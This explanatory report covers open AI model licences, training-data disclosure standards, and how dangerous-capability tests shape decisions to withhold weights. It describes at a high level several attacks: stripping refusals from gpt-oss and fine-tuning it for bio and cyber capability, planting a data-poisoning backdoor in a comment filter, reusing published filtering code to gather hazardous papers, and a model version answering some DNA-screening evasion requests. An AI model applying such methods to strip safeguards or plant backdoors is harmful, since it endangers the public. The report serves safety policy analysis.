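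San Francisco's City Attorney did sue, in August 2024, over websites that used altered open models to make such images. The case relied on California's business law, not the models' licences. Henderson and Lemley want more reliance on public law, with legislatures deciding which uses of AI are harmful and banning them, partly because private terms can also discourage honest research and limit competition.

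California's AI Transparency Act combines licence terms with statutory duties. It requires companies to put hidden labels in what their systems generate, and to make anyone who licenses the system keep the labelling working. A company that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because the duty to stop is in a statute, it doesn't depend on whether anyone owns the weights, but someone still has to discover that the labels are gone before the licence is revoked.

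### Safety terms and commercial terms

Licences often mix bans on harmful use with terms that protect the developer's business. Meta's Llama licences are the best-known example. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, incorporates a policy against uses such as violence, weapons development and fraud. It also requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for a separate licence. That clause, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, affects a handful of its largest rivals but does not apply to individual fraudsters.

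Llama 2's licence also banned people from using the model or its outputs to improve other large language models. Meta dropped that ban in 2024 with Llama 3.1, and instead asked developers who train a model this way and distribute it to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

Llama 4's acceptable use policy also bars people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, from using its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. They may still use products that others build with the models. This exclusion is in the same document as the bans on violence and fraud, although using the models is no more harmful in France than in Switzerland, which is outside the EU.

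Open-source definitions reject all of these terms, but the terms differ a good deal in practice. A commercial term applies to companies that the developer can identify, and the developer has money at stake if they ignore it. It may therefore have more influence than a ban on harassment, even though it could be legally weaker. Henderson and Lemley expect restrictions on competitors to do especially badly in court, because competition law and rules against the misuse of intellectual property may also count against them.

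### The move to permissive licences

Several developers have dropped their use restrictions. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, attached a list of banned uses to its V3 model in December 2024, but a month later it released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such list. Chae and colleagues write that DeepSeek keeps its restrictive agreement for all models except small ones trained to imitate larger ones, which is true of the original V3 but not of R1. The Allen Institute for AI also dropped the use restrictions on Dolma, a collection of training text, which allowed it to publish the models it trained on Dolma under Apache 2.0.

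Google's earlier Gemma models came with a policy on prohibited uses. In 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, and Z.AI released GLM-5 under the MIT licence. Nvidia, which had written its own licence for open models, adopted OpenMDW, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation.

OpenMDW is an attempt to deal with the uncertainty about what the law protects. It covers a model and any accompanying data, documentation and software, and grants whatever rights the developer may have in them under copyright, patent, database or trade secret law, so users don't need to know which of these applies to weights. Anyone who redistributes the material must include the licence and keep the notices of origin. A user who sues claiming that the material infringes a patent or copyright loses the rights. The licence bans no uses and sets no conditions on what people do with the model's outputs.

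The movement hasn't all been in one direction. Stable Diffusion began with use restrictions, switched to an open-source licence and then returned to a RAIL licence. Chae and colleagues also found popular models under altered versions of the MIT licence. The one for Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. This requirement doesn't ban any use.

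Developers who choose permissive licences may still worry about misuse. Microsoft releases its Phi models under open-source licences and asks users to think carefully before applying them in high-risk settings. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* argues that developers are struggling with the uncertainty of terms that nobody has standardised or tested. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep licences simple. Contractor and colleagues cite research on ordinary software in which permissive licences attracted more contributors, and people sometimes abandoned projects with stricter licences for competing ones.

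### Companies with lawyers, and everyone else

A use restriction can work without a lawsuit. Large organisations have lawyers who check the licence on every piece of software, and Contractor and colleagues expect those organisations to obey the terms rather than risk expensive litigation. If a company working for an immigration agency wanted to use a BLOOM model to predict which asylum applicants would commit fraud, its lawyers would find that the licence bans almost exactly that use. They would probably tell the company to choose another model, even if they doubted the ban would hold up in court, as long as they thought a court case would cost more than switching. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so the evidence is mostly lawyers' accounts of how companies behave and a few stories like IBM's.

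A ban in the licence also gives companies that host models a reason to close an account or remove an altered model, and they can do so without a court order.

The same caution affects people who mean no harm. A hospital's lawyers will take the ban on medical advice as seriously as the contractor's lawyers take the ban on predicting fraud. A university researcher studying steganography may have to abandon a project that a hobbyist could continue unnoticed.

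Mitchell thinks a legal threat can deter people surprisingly well if they read the terms and could be found and held to account. Most people who make fake sexual images at home don't meet those conditions. Mitchell warns that even if a developer identified one of them, sued and won, it might get little more than a promise to stop.

A determined attacker has even less reason to care about the licence. They can download the weights anonymously and run them offline, where the developer would never learn of the breach.

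## How much must an open-source AI developer disclose about training data?

Dropping a list of banned uses isn't enough to make a model open source under the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which also requires developers to disclose information about training data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, Falcon, Grok, Llama and Mistral would have failed an earlier draft of the definition even under open-source licences, because their developers hadn't disclosed enough about their data. The research models Pythia and OLMo would have passed.

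### What the OSAID requires

The OSAID requires developers to provide "data information" with enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", but they don't have to make the training data itself available (BigDATAwire, 2024). It is a common mistake to think they do. One example is the headline of OODA Loop's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition*, although the text below it refers only to details about the data.

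Suppose a laboratory trains a speech recogniser on confidential hospital recordings, a radio archive that a broadcaster sells, and free audiobooks. It must publish a complete description of all three, including the recordings it cannot share. The description must explain where the data came from, what it covers, and how the laboratory obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. The laboratory must also list the publicly available data, here the audiobooks, and say where to find it. It must list the data that people can get from third parties, even for a fee, which here means the radio archive. The laboratory doesn't have to release any of the recordings, but it must release the complete code used to prepare the data and train the system.

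The Open Source Initiative doesn't define "substantially equivalent". Another team could follow the laboratory's description, use recordings from its own hospital and build a system with the same average accuracy that understands elderly speakers less well. People could reasonably disagree about whether the two systems were equivalent. The earlier draft referred to recreating the system "using the same or similar data". Version 1.0 drops those words but seems to keep the idea. The initiative compared data information to a recipe that gives the ingredients, where the cook bought them and how to prepare the dish.

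The Open Source Initiative has added to the confusion. Its *How we passed the AI conundrums* summarises the rule as "Require all the data that is legally shareable", which is stricter than the definition. By that summary, a company that paid people to write 50,000 sample conversations and owns them outright would have to share them, because it legally could. Under the definition, a full description seems to be enough, because neither list covers data that only the developer has.

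*The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) reports a complaint by Sam Johnston, a Debian developer, that the initiative's FAQ sorts data into four categories "only to accept any data, or none". Johnston is right that a developer can meet the definition without releasing any data, but he is unfair to the required description of the data, a demanding requirement that most of the well-known models in the initiative's trial failed.

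### The Free Software Foundation and the Conservancy

The Free Software Foundation wants developers to release the training data itself. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025) quotes the foundation's position that a machine-learning application is free only if all the training data, and the scripts for processing it, carry the four freedoms. Anyone would have to be free to study, change and share the data.

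The foundation regards nonfree software as unethical, but it accepts that a developer may have a good moral reason to withhold data, such as the privacy of patients. It would still call the application nonfree, but says using it could be "ethically excusable" if it did a specialised job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. The software in the application would have to be free. The developer would also have to distribute the application in a form that lets users train it further, retrain it from scratch with different data, or both.

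On the Open Source Initiative's forum, a defender of the OSAID argued in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* that this brings the foundation close to the initiative's position. The two are close on medical models, since both would accept a hospital using one even if the patients' records are not released. But the foundation would not call the model free, and it would not excuse an ordinary chatbot trained on private messages. The OSAID would let the chatbot's developer call it open source if it met the other requirements.

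The Free Software Foundation hasn't finished its criteria. Two of its staff, Kooyman and Siewicz, presented them as work in progress in February 2025. In their slides, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, they said they were not machine-learning experts and had no deadline. The Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team* page still describes the work as under way. The foundation still demands data, though, and in a statement reposted in Tux Machines' *The FSF doesn't usually sue for copyright infringement, but when we do* (2026), it urged Anthropic and other developers to give every user the complete training inputs.

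The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, criticised the OSAID within days of its release. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objected that the public could not reproduce a system without stronger rules on disclosing and licensing the training data. He blamed the Open Source Initiative for deciding that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless. In his view, this gave too much influence to companies that would profit if the definition covered their models.

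Kühn was much less certain what the right rule would be. He thought freely licensed public data was the ideal, but he did not know whether it was the only way to respect users' rights, and he expected a good answer to take at least a decade. He wanted the initiative to call its text "recommendations" in the meantime. He also pointed out that programmers had written the original Open Source Definition for programmers, but that AI models are also trained on the work of novelists, painters and musicians, and that the initiative had not involved these groups in drafting the OSAID.

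### Debian's unfinished vote

Debian came close to voting on the question in 2025. The main section of its software archive accepts only work that meets its free software guidelines. In April, the developer Mo Zhou proposed that a model released without its original training data or training program should not qualify, even under a free licence. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records eight supporters. Zhou left open whether such models could go in the archive's "non-free" section, and thanked developers for releasing useful models under permissive licences. An appendix to the proposal, *Related Efforts for Reference*, noted that a model might comply with the OSAID and still fail Zhou's test.

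Another developer thought this was too lenient. The *Counter-Proposal* (2025) would have required developers to train only on legally obtained works and to honour each work's licence. Debian would not have accepted a model that broke these rules, even as non-free software.

Neither rule took effect. Zhou (2025), in *withdrawing Proposal A*, wrote that the community was underprepared and that people couldn't tell what the vote would mean in practice. Nobody had a list of the packages it would affect, so he sketched a program to search the archive for files that might contain models. Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, then withdrew a competing proposal so that an accidental vote would be less likely. Debian voted on AI in August 2026, but that *General Resolution* (2026) concerned the use of language models within the project.

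The withdrawal is not a decision for or against requiring data.

### Is training data a model's source code?

The free software movement defines source code as the form of a program preferred for making changes to it. Programmers write and edit source code, and a compiler turns it into a file that a computer can run but people can hardly read.

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, and the security expert Bruce Schneier say that training data is the source code of a model. The comparison has some merit because people choose the data, an automatic process turns it into weights, and nobody can read the result. A contributor to a Debian policy discussion, *Explain why freedom matters here*, argued that models can't be source code because they are hard or impossible to analyse directly. The critic who opened the forum discussion about the Free Software Foundation argued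 that collecting and curating the data is most of the work for many models, and that outsiders can't contribute to that work if they can't see it.

Developers change models in ways that have no good equivalent in ordinary software. Even a small change to a program can be very difficult for someone who has only the compiled file. A developer who has only a model's weights can fine-tune them with new examples, and the original developer often does the same because retraining from scratch would cost far more. By the "preferred form" test, the weights are the source for some changes and the data is the source for others.

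The Free Software Foundation avoids this argument. Kooyman and Siewicz say in their slides that the non-software parts of a machine-learning application have no equivalent of source code. They ask for the data anyway, because users need it to control their computing. This is a better basis for the debate, because people can check what users can and can't do without the data.

### One faulty comment filter

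Suppose a newspaper downloads the weights of a model that flags abusive comments from readers. The model works well but flags many harmless comments written in Scots. The newspaper doesn't have the training data, but it can collect a few thousand harmless Scots comments and fine-tune the model on them, which will probably reduce the false alarms. It could also teach the model a new house rule, such as a ban on naming people who are on trial. Many users will never need to do more than this kind of fine-tuning.

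The newspaper can't learn from fine-tuning what caused the problem, though. Perhaps the people who labelled the original comments mistook unfamiliar words for insults. If the newspaper had the data, it could find those comments, correct the labels and retrain the model. In the Free Software Foundation's *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications* (2025), a recording of the February talk, a speaker said that, as far as he knew, further training couldn't remove a bias the model had already learned. The talk later listed this as an open question. Even if further training can remove the bias, without the data the newspaper can correct only the faults it notices, and it can test the repaired model only on the kinds of comment it thinks to try.

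A deliberate fault would be harder to find. Someone might have created a backdoor by planting training examples that teach the model to approve any comment containing a particular phrase, however abusive the rest is. Zhou planned to build a backdoor into a small model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and then ask people who regard weights as the preferred form for changes to remove it by editing the weights. He worried that if Debian distributed such a model, the fault would spread to everyone who built on Debian. With the training data, the newspaper could look for the planted comments, but it might not find them, because a dishonest developer could train on one dataset and publish a clean one.

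Data information would give the newspaper part of what it needs. The description might reveal that all the labellers came from one American city, which would be a strong clue. The newspaper could then have Scots speakers label a new set of comments and train a replacement using the developer's code. But it couldn't find the individual comments that caused the fault unless they came from a public dataset the developer had listed.

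Some comment filters are small enough for a newspaper to retrain. With a leading language model, the newspaper could search the training data but couldn't afford the retraining needed to act on most of what it found. The data for such models is therefore useful mainly for inspection.

### Privacy, copyright and data from the web

The Open Source Initiative's main practical objection is that developers often can't share their data lawfully. Medical records are the clearest case. With web text, a developer may be allowed to collect it for training but not to distribute copies, and the rules differ between countries. The maintainers of the Pile, the dataset behind Pythia, took it down after an allegation of copyright infringement. The initiative thought people could probably share it legally in Japan, but was unsure about the European Union. It asked whether a model trained on such data would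 be open source only in Japan, and whether it would stop being open source if somebody withdrew the data.

Some training methods never produce a dataset that anyone could publish. In federated learning, for example, a model learns from data that stays on many separate devices or in separate institutions.

The initiative also argues that freely shareable data is a tiny fraction of what a powerful system needs, so a strict rule would confine open-source AI to a niche. Critics point to several releases from 2024. The French company Pleias published more than two trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of permissively licensed text, with information about its origin. The Allen Institute for AI and the chipmaker AMD released language models with open training data. Pleias's release is the better counterexample, because the initiative says the Allen Institute's dataset, Dolma, has the same legal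 uncertainties as the Pile. None of these releases shows that shareable data is enough to train a model as capable as the leading ones.

The Free Software Foundation replies that large language models shouldn't determine the rule for other machine-learning systems. Many smaller systems use manageable amounts of data, and a strict standard might encourage people to build more of them. The foundation is content to call useful systems nonfree if they can't meet the standard. In the Debian debate recorded in *General Resolution* (2025), one participant similarly doubted that the cost of storing raw data was much of an obstacle for the models already in the next Debian release.

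The initiative defends its compromise by comparing it to the text editor Emacs, which is open source even when it runs on a Mac and depends on Apple's closed system libraries. Similarly, a developer might build a bone-cancer detector from X-rays it cannot share, and others could use the developer's code and description to train a similar system on their own X-rays. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because Apple's libraries are outside Emacs and a programmer can change every line of Emacs without them. The X-rays helped to determine the detector's weights, so replacing them produces a different detector. The initiative also suggests that the developer would supply an anonymised sample of the X-rays, which would help, but the OSAID doesn't require one.

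Publishing even a description of training data increases a developer's legal risk. The initiative suspects that the companies behind closed models used the same disputed data as open projects, but says this is much harder to prove. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and passed four. By March 2026 they had found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Since small teams had managed the work, expense doesn't justify a large company's failure to publish a summary, though fear of lawsuits may be a real reason for it.

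How hard it is to list training data depends on what the list must include. A Californian bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called this practically impossible, partly because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of such works. The OSAID asks for data sources and where to find them, so a developer can comply without knowing who owns each work.

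### When disclosure could be dangerous

An audience member at the Free Software Foundation's talk raised the case of systems that detect images of child sexual abuse. A developer may need such images to train one, but nobody should publish them. The speakers had no settled answer. They said that such a system might be morally justifiable even though it was nonfree, and hoped that a strict standard would push people to look for other ways to build one.

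The OSAID requires the developer to list all publicly available training data and where to obtain it, though not to publish the images themselves. If some of the images came from public websites, a complete list would be a directory of abuse material. The definition has no exception for this, although a sensible reader would assume that its drafters never intended such a result.

Biological data raises a similar but milder problem. An attacker learns very little from knowing that a model was trained on a large public database of genetic sequences. The risk is greater if the developer identifies a small set of measurements showing which mutations make a virus spread more easily, and says where to get it.

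A developer's filtering code may reveal more than its list of training data. Some developers remove hazardous material before training. They don't have to list what they removed, because the OSAID covers only data "used to train the system", but they must describe their filtering methods and publish the filtering code. Someone could run that code on the same collection of scientific papers, keep the ones it rejects, which are those the developer considered most dangerous, and fine-tune the model on them.

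How much publishing the filter would help an attacker is uncertain. The papers would already be public, and an expert could probably think of the same search terms. A novice would gain more, because the filter would sort the papers for them. Publishing the filter would also let other developers use it and biologists point out what it missed. A developer could reduce the danger by describing the filter in general terms and keeping the search terms secret, but that would not be the "full specification" of the filtering that the OSAID requires.

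### What the exceptions allow

The OSAID mentions "unshareable data" without saying what makes data unshareable. The phrase could cover data that is too dangerous to release as well as data that is illegal to release. The ambiguity hardly matters in practice, because the definition never requires developers to release the data itself. A developer can withhold a dangerous dataset without giving a reason, but must still publish the description, the lists and the code.

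The G7 text of May 2026 takes a different position. Its label "Open Source AI" covers weights, deployment code, training code "and possibly full training data". "Possibly" suggests the data is optional, but the next sentence allows exceptions only where sharing is "legally or technically impossible", which makes sense only if full data is the normal requirement. On that reading, the standards treat withheld data as follows.

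| Standard | Illegal to share | Lawful but dangerous to share | Kept back for commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAID 1.0 | Description is enough | Description is enough | Description seems to be enough |
| G7 "Open Source AI" | Description is enough | Label requires the data | Label requires the data |
| Free Software Foundation's position | Nonfree, though use may be excusable | Nonfree, though use may be excusable | Nonfree |
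| Debian's Proposal A (withdrawn) | Not in the main archive | Not in the main archive | Not in the main archive |

The foundation hasn't discussed dangerous data as such, so its entry in that column extends what it says about valid moral reasons.

Under the G7 wording, a laboratory that could lawfully publish its virus measurements, but thinks doing so would be reckless, can't call its model "Open Source AI" and would have to use a lower label. If the laboratory had instead obtained the measurements from a repository that vets researchers and forbids them to pass the data on, sharing would arguably be legally impossible, and the exception would apply. Under the OSAID, the developer could list such a repository as a third-party source, although the definition mentions only sources that charge a fee, not sources that turn applicants away.

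When the G7 exception applies, the developer must provide information about the missing data instead. The glossary copies most of the OSAID's list of what this information should contain, but omits the test of whether a skilled person could use it to build a substantially equivalent system. It therefore doesn't specify what the information must be sufficient for. It also says that the information "must should include" the listed contents, which leaves unclear whether they are compulsory. The exception covers only the training data, not the training code, which the G7 defines to include the code for filtering data.

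## How do capability tests lead a developer to withhold weights?

A developer that considers some of its training data too dangerous to publish can often still release the model. The decision is harder when the trained model itself is dangerous. Several developers now test their models for dangerous abilities before deciding how to release them. They have published a lot about the tests but much less about how the results lead them to withhold weights.

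### From a test result to a form of release

The developer first chooses a kind of harm and works out how a model might contribute to it. Meta did this for Muse Spark, a model it launched in April 2026 to run its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lists three outcomes to prevent in chemistry and biology: people with low or moderate skill getting weapons of low or medium impact, skilled groups getting weapons as destructive as known ones, and skilled groups developing biological weapons with new capabilities. The report describes specific scenarios under these outcomes, such as a small cell with little training completing a complex laboratory procedure.

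The developer then tests the model with its safeguards off, because a model that refuses every dangerous question will score zero even if it could answer them all. Developers often use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse.

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". Because such a test would be unsafe, developers instead give the model substitute tasks, such as answering questions about virology or finding a mistake in laboratory instructions.

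Next, the developer compares the results with a threshold. Meta asks whether releasing the model could "substantially contribute" to any of its scenarios. Muse Spark did well enough that Meta could not rule this out, so Meta rated the model "high risk" before safeguards. However, Meta didn't show that Muse Spark would help anyone make a weapon, and no formula turns the test scores into a rating.

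Finally, the developer chooses how to release the model and which safeguards to add. Meta trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, and added systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor users' behaviour over time. It judged that these safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model in Meta AI.

In practice the steps overlap, because a developer usually designs the tests with a form of release in mind. Meta planned to offer Muse Spark only in its own products, so it concentrated on the first two outcomes and postponed a full assessment of the risk of new biological weapons until a future release required one.

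### Why published weights need a harsher test

Suppose a model with its safeguards off gives useful answers to 80 of 100 dangerous questions, and a company's filters block 79 of those answers. If the company offers the model as a hosted service, it can reasonably base its decision on the one answer that gets through, as long as it has tested the filters well. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to assume that an attacker will get all 80. The attacker might also fine-tune the model until it answers 90.

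A developer that hosts its model can also act after someone misuses it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused its Claude models, including in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because the models run on systems it oversees.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of published weights should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious person could modify the model, including fine-tuning. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its Muse Spark tests because it assumed users wouldn't have the weights. That makes sense for a hosted assistant, but Meta's final rating of "moderate or lower" therefore applies only to the hosted version.

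### GPT-2

OpenAI first held back weights before it had any thresholds. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of the four versions, with 124 million parameters (individual weights). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts on social media. OpenAI published the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

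Larger models tended to write coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI used what it learned from each version to decide whether to release the next. It also gave outside partners early access. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether people fell for disinformation written by the model, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The Cornell team found that larger versions brought diminishing returns in how hard the text was for people to detect.

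OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct evidence that anyone had misused it. These discussions had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the model had attracted them. They also warned that states and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe, so the monitoring could reveal little about the people most able to misuse the model.

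Other people had begun to copy GPT-2 before OpenAI finished releasing it. One student built a version and decided not to publish it after talking to researchers, while another group published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. The delay had given researchers and the public time to prepare, but Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce the model from what OpenAI had already described.

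OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it thought people might misuse the model, but it had not measured how much the model would help them do so. Solaiman later wrote that the decision caused a debate, though some people still recommend staged release.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI used a more direct method in 2025, when its researchers tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity before the company published them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

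The researchers first removed the model's refusals. They used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for the outputs the trainer wants, and rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

They then tried to make it more capable. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it worked, and gave it specialist questions and laboratory instructions containing deliberate errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

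The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On one that asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned model scored higher than the human experts. Testing only the ordinary version would have badly underestimated what an attacker could get from the weights. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

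OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had already judged to be below its High threshold. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models had about the same average score. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web search. R1 was one of the strongest open-weight models at the time.

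The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and many of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Every version scored below o3. Without hints, all the models failed every task on practice computer networks, a test that is closer to a real attack. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, but would probably struggle to do so unnoticed on somebody else's live system.

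OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also decided that the release wouldn't significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to publish.

The study has limits, several of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training sets were small and their tools fairly simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more capability out of the model. They also didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. But they didn't fine-tune the rival open models either, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

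They also warned against relying only on comparisons with other models, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach High.

This is the most thorough of these tests for deciding whether to publish weights, and OpenAI then published them. That doesn't make the test a formality, but OpenAI designed it, ran most of it and judged the result. The company asked outside experts for advice and adopted only some of their recommendations.

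### When the weights were never on offer

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so a worrying test result doesn't affect whether it publishes them, but it can affect which features people get and who gets them. The Irish Times reports that Fable, Anthropic's leading model, passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an earlier model, Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer for those subjects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet people who want access to more advanced abilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that such schemes would be needed for the sciences and could build on pharmaceutical companies' existing rules for handling dangerous material.

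OpenAI has published the weights of some models, but it offers its flagship models as hosted services. In September 2026 it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of its two thresholds. The designation affected how OpenAI protected the model and who could use it, but it did not cancel a planned release of its weights.

Tests of a successor show more clearly what those safeguards do. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the model. One had all its normal protections, another had its external biological filters switched off, and a third, the "railfree" version, also lacked the model's own safeguards. SecureBio asked them to help evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The railfree version scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

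With only the filters switched off, the model refused 2.1% of these requests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full protections had blocked every request throughout, so the fault would have helped users only if they got past the filters. OpenAI corrected the fault before launch, but if people had already downloaded the weights, it could not have corrected their copies.

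These results are a reason not to publish the weights, but OpenAI had not planned to publish them. The case of a developer that has published its earlier models is better evidence of whether safety findings can change a decision.

### Meta's Muse models

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years. Muse Spark was the first model it released without publishing the weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. During the rest of 2026, Meta withheld the weights of some Muse models and published those of others.

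| Model | Launch | Form of release |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Hosted |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Hosted |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Weights, under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder | By October 2026 | Hosted |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Weights, under Meta's own terms |

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave the most direct explanation of the April decision. He told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted in Telecom Live's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*, that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas" early in its training, particularly in biology. Telecom Live presents this as the reason the model stayed private.

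The evidence that the biology result led Meta to withhold the weights comes from what an executive told a reporter. The abstract and governance section of the Muse Spark report explain why Meta considered the model safe enough for its assistant, but neither gives the result as a reason for withholding the weights. Nor does *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post about Meta's safety rules published the day the model launched.

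The result was probably still enough to justify caution. Meta had rated Muse Spark high risk before safeguards, and some of the safeguards that lowered the rating worked only on its own servers. Even without maliciously fine-tuning the model, Meta could see that publishing the weights would remove those safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again describes a model that reached "high risk" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" afterwards.

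A developer might keep its strongest model private and publish a smaller one that has fewer dangerous abilities. Muse Glimmer could have been an easy compromise of this kind. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Meta trained it by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. But a small model can still be dangerous, and a distilled model may pick up some of the larger one's knowledge, so it needs tests of its own.

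On 15 October Meta also published a larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, says the model is based on Muse Spark 1.2 and had extra safety training for use outside Meta's services. Meta had kept the Muse Spark line closed for about six months. The more powerful Muse Wonder is still available only as a service.

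It is unclear how the extra training answers the concern Wang described. If Muse Spark 1.2 was also high risk before safeguards, the training would have to keep working after people had downloaded the weights and tried to undo it. OpenAI had removed gpt-oss's refusals almost completely, and in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to do the same to the open-weight models it tested. Meta could have resolved this by showing that the new training resists tampering or that version 1.2 is less capable in biology, but news reports on the release include no test results for either.

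Z.AI also published GLM-5.3's weights after a delay, but it used the time for security testing. Meta's statements in April and October are harder to connect.

### What the safety frameworks require

Meta's framework, as its April post summarises it, applies the same standards to open models, hosted models and models with controlled API access. Meta says it will deploy a model only when it meets those standards. The standards cover the risk that remains after safeguards, and fewer safeguards last on an open model. Meta could therefore be allowed to host a model but not to release its weights.

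OpenAI's rule for deploying High models has a similar effect. In biology, a model is High if it could give novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI could reduce that risk enough for a hosted model with filters and monitoring, but for published weights it would need protections that an attacker couldn't remove. Wallace and colleagues suggest that if even small open models begin to reach High, developers will need new methods, such as ways to stop people fine-tuning a model for certain tasks. Guerra says it is unclear whether anyone will ever make safeguards fully resistant to tampering. Until someone does, the rule probably comes close to banning OpenAI from publishing a High model, although it isn't written as a ban.

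Z.AI and Concordia AI's proposal explicitly sets a lower threshold for open weights than for hosted models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that Anthropic supports "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities", and calls the statement ambiguous. The statement omits what a developer would most need to know, which is how dangerous an ability has to be before the weights should stay private.

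### Safety and commercial interest

Keeping weights private also protects a developer's income. If Meta publishes a model under a permissive licence, other companies can host it and sell access without paying Meta. The Decoder's article on the April launch mentions Meta's enormous spending on infrastructure and staff, and *Life After Llama* describes Meta as positioning itself to compete for business customers. A company with no concern about biological weapons might therefore also have withheld the weights.

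Meta's later behaviour gives sceptics more evidence. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement before selling API access to Muse Spark Open. That term protects Meta from competing hosts but does not address weapons. TechCentral.ie reports that Wang cited both security and performance as reasons Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed.

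Developers can have commercial reasons to publish, too. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggested that Meta's return to open models in August might be an attempt to regain momentum after its recent models fell behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play* linked the October release to the growing strength of Chinese open-weight models. A company that wants to publish has an incentive to find low risk, so its reassuring test results deserve as much suspicion as another company's alarming ones.

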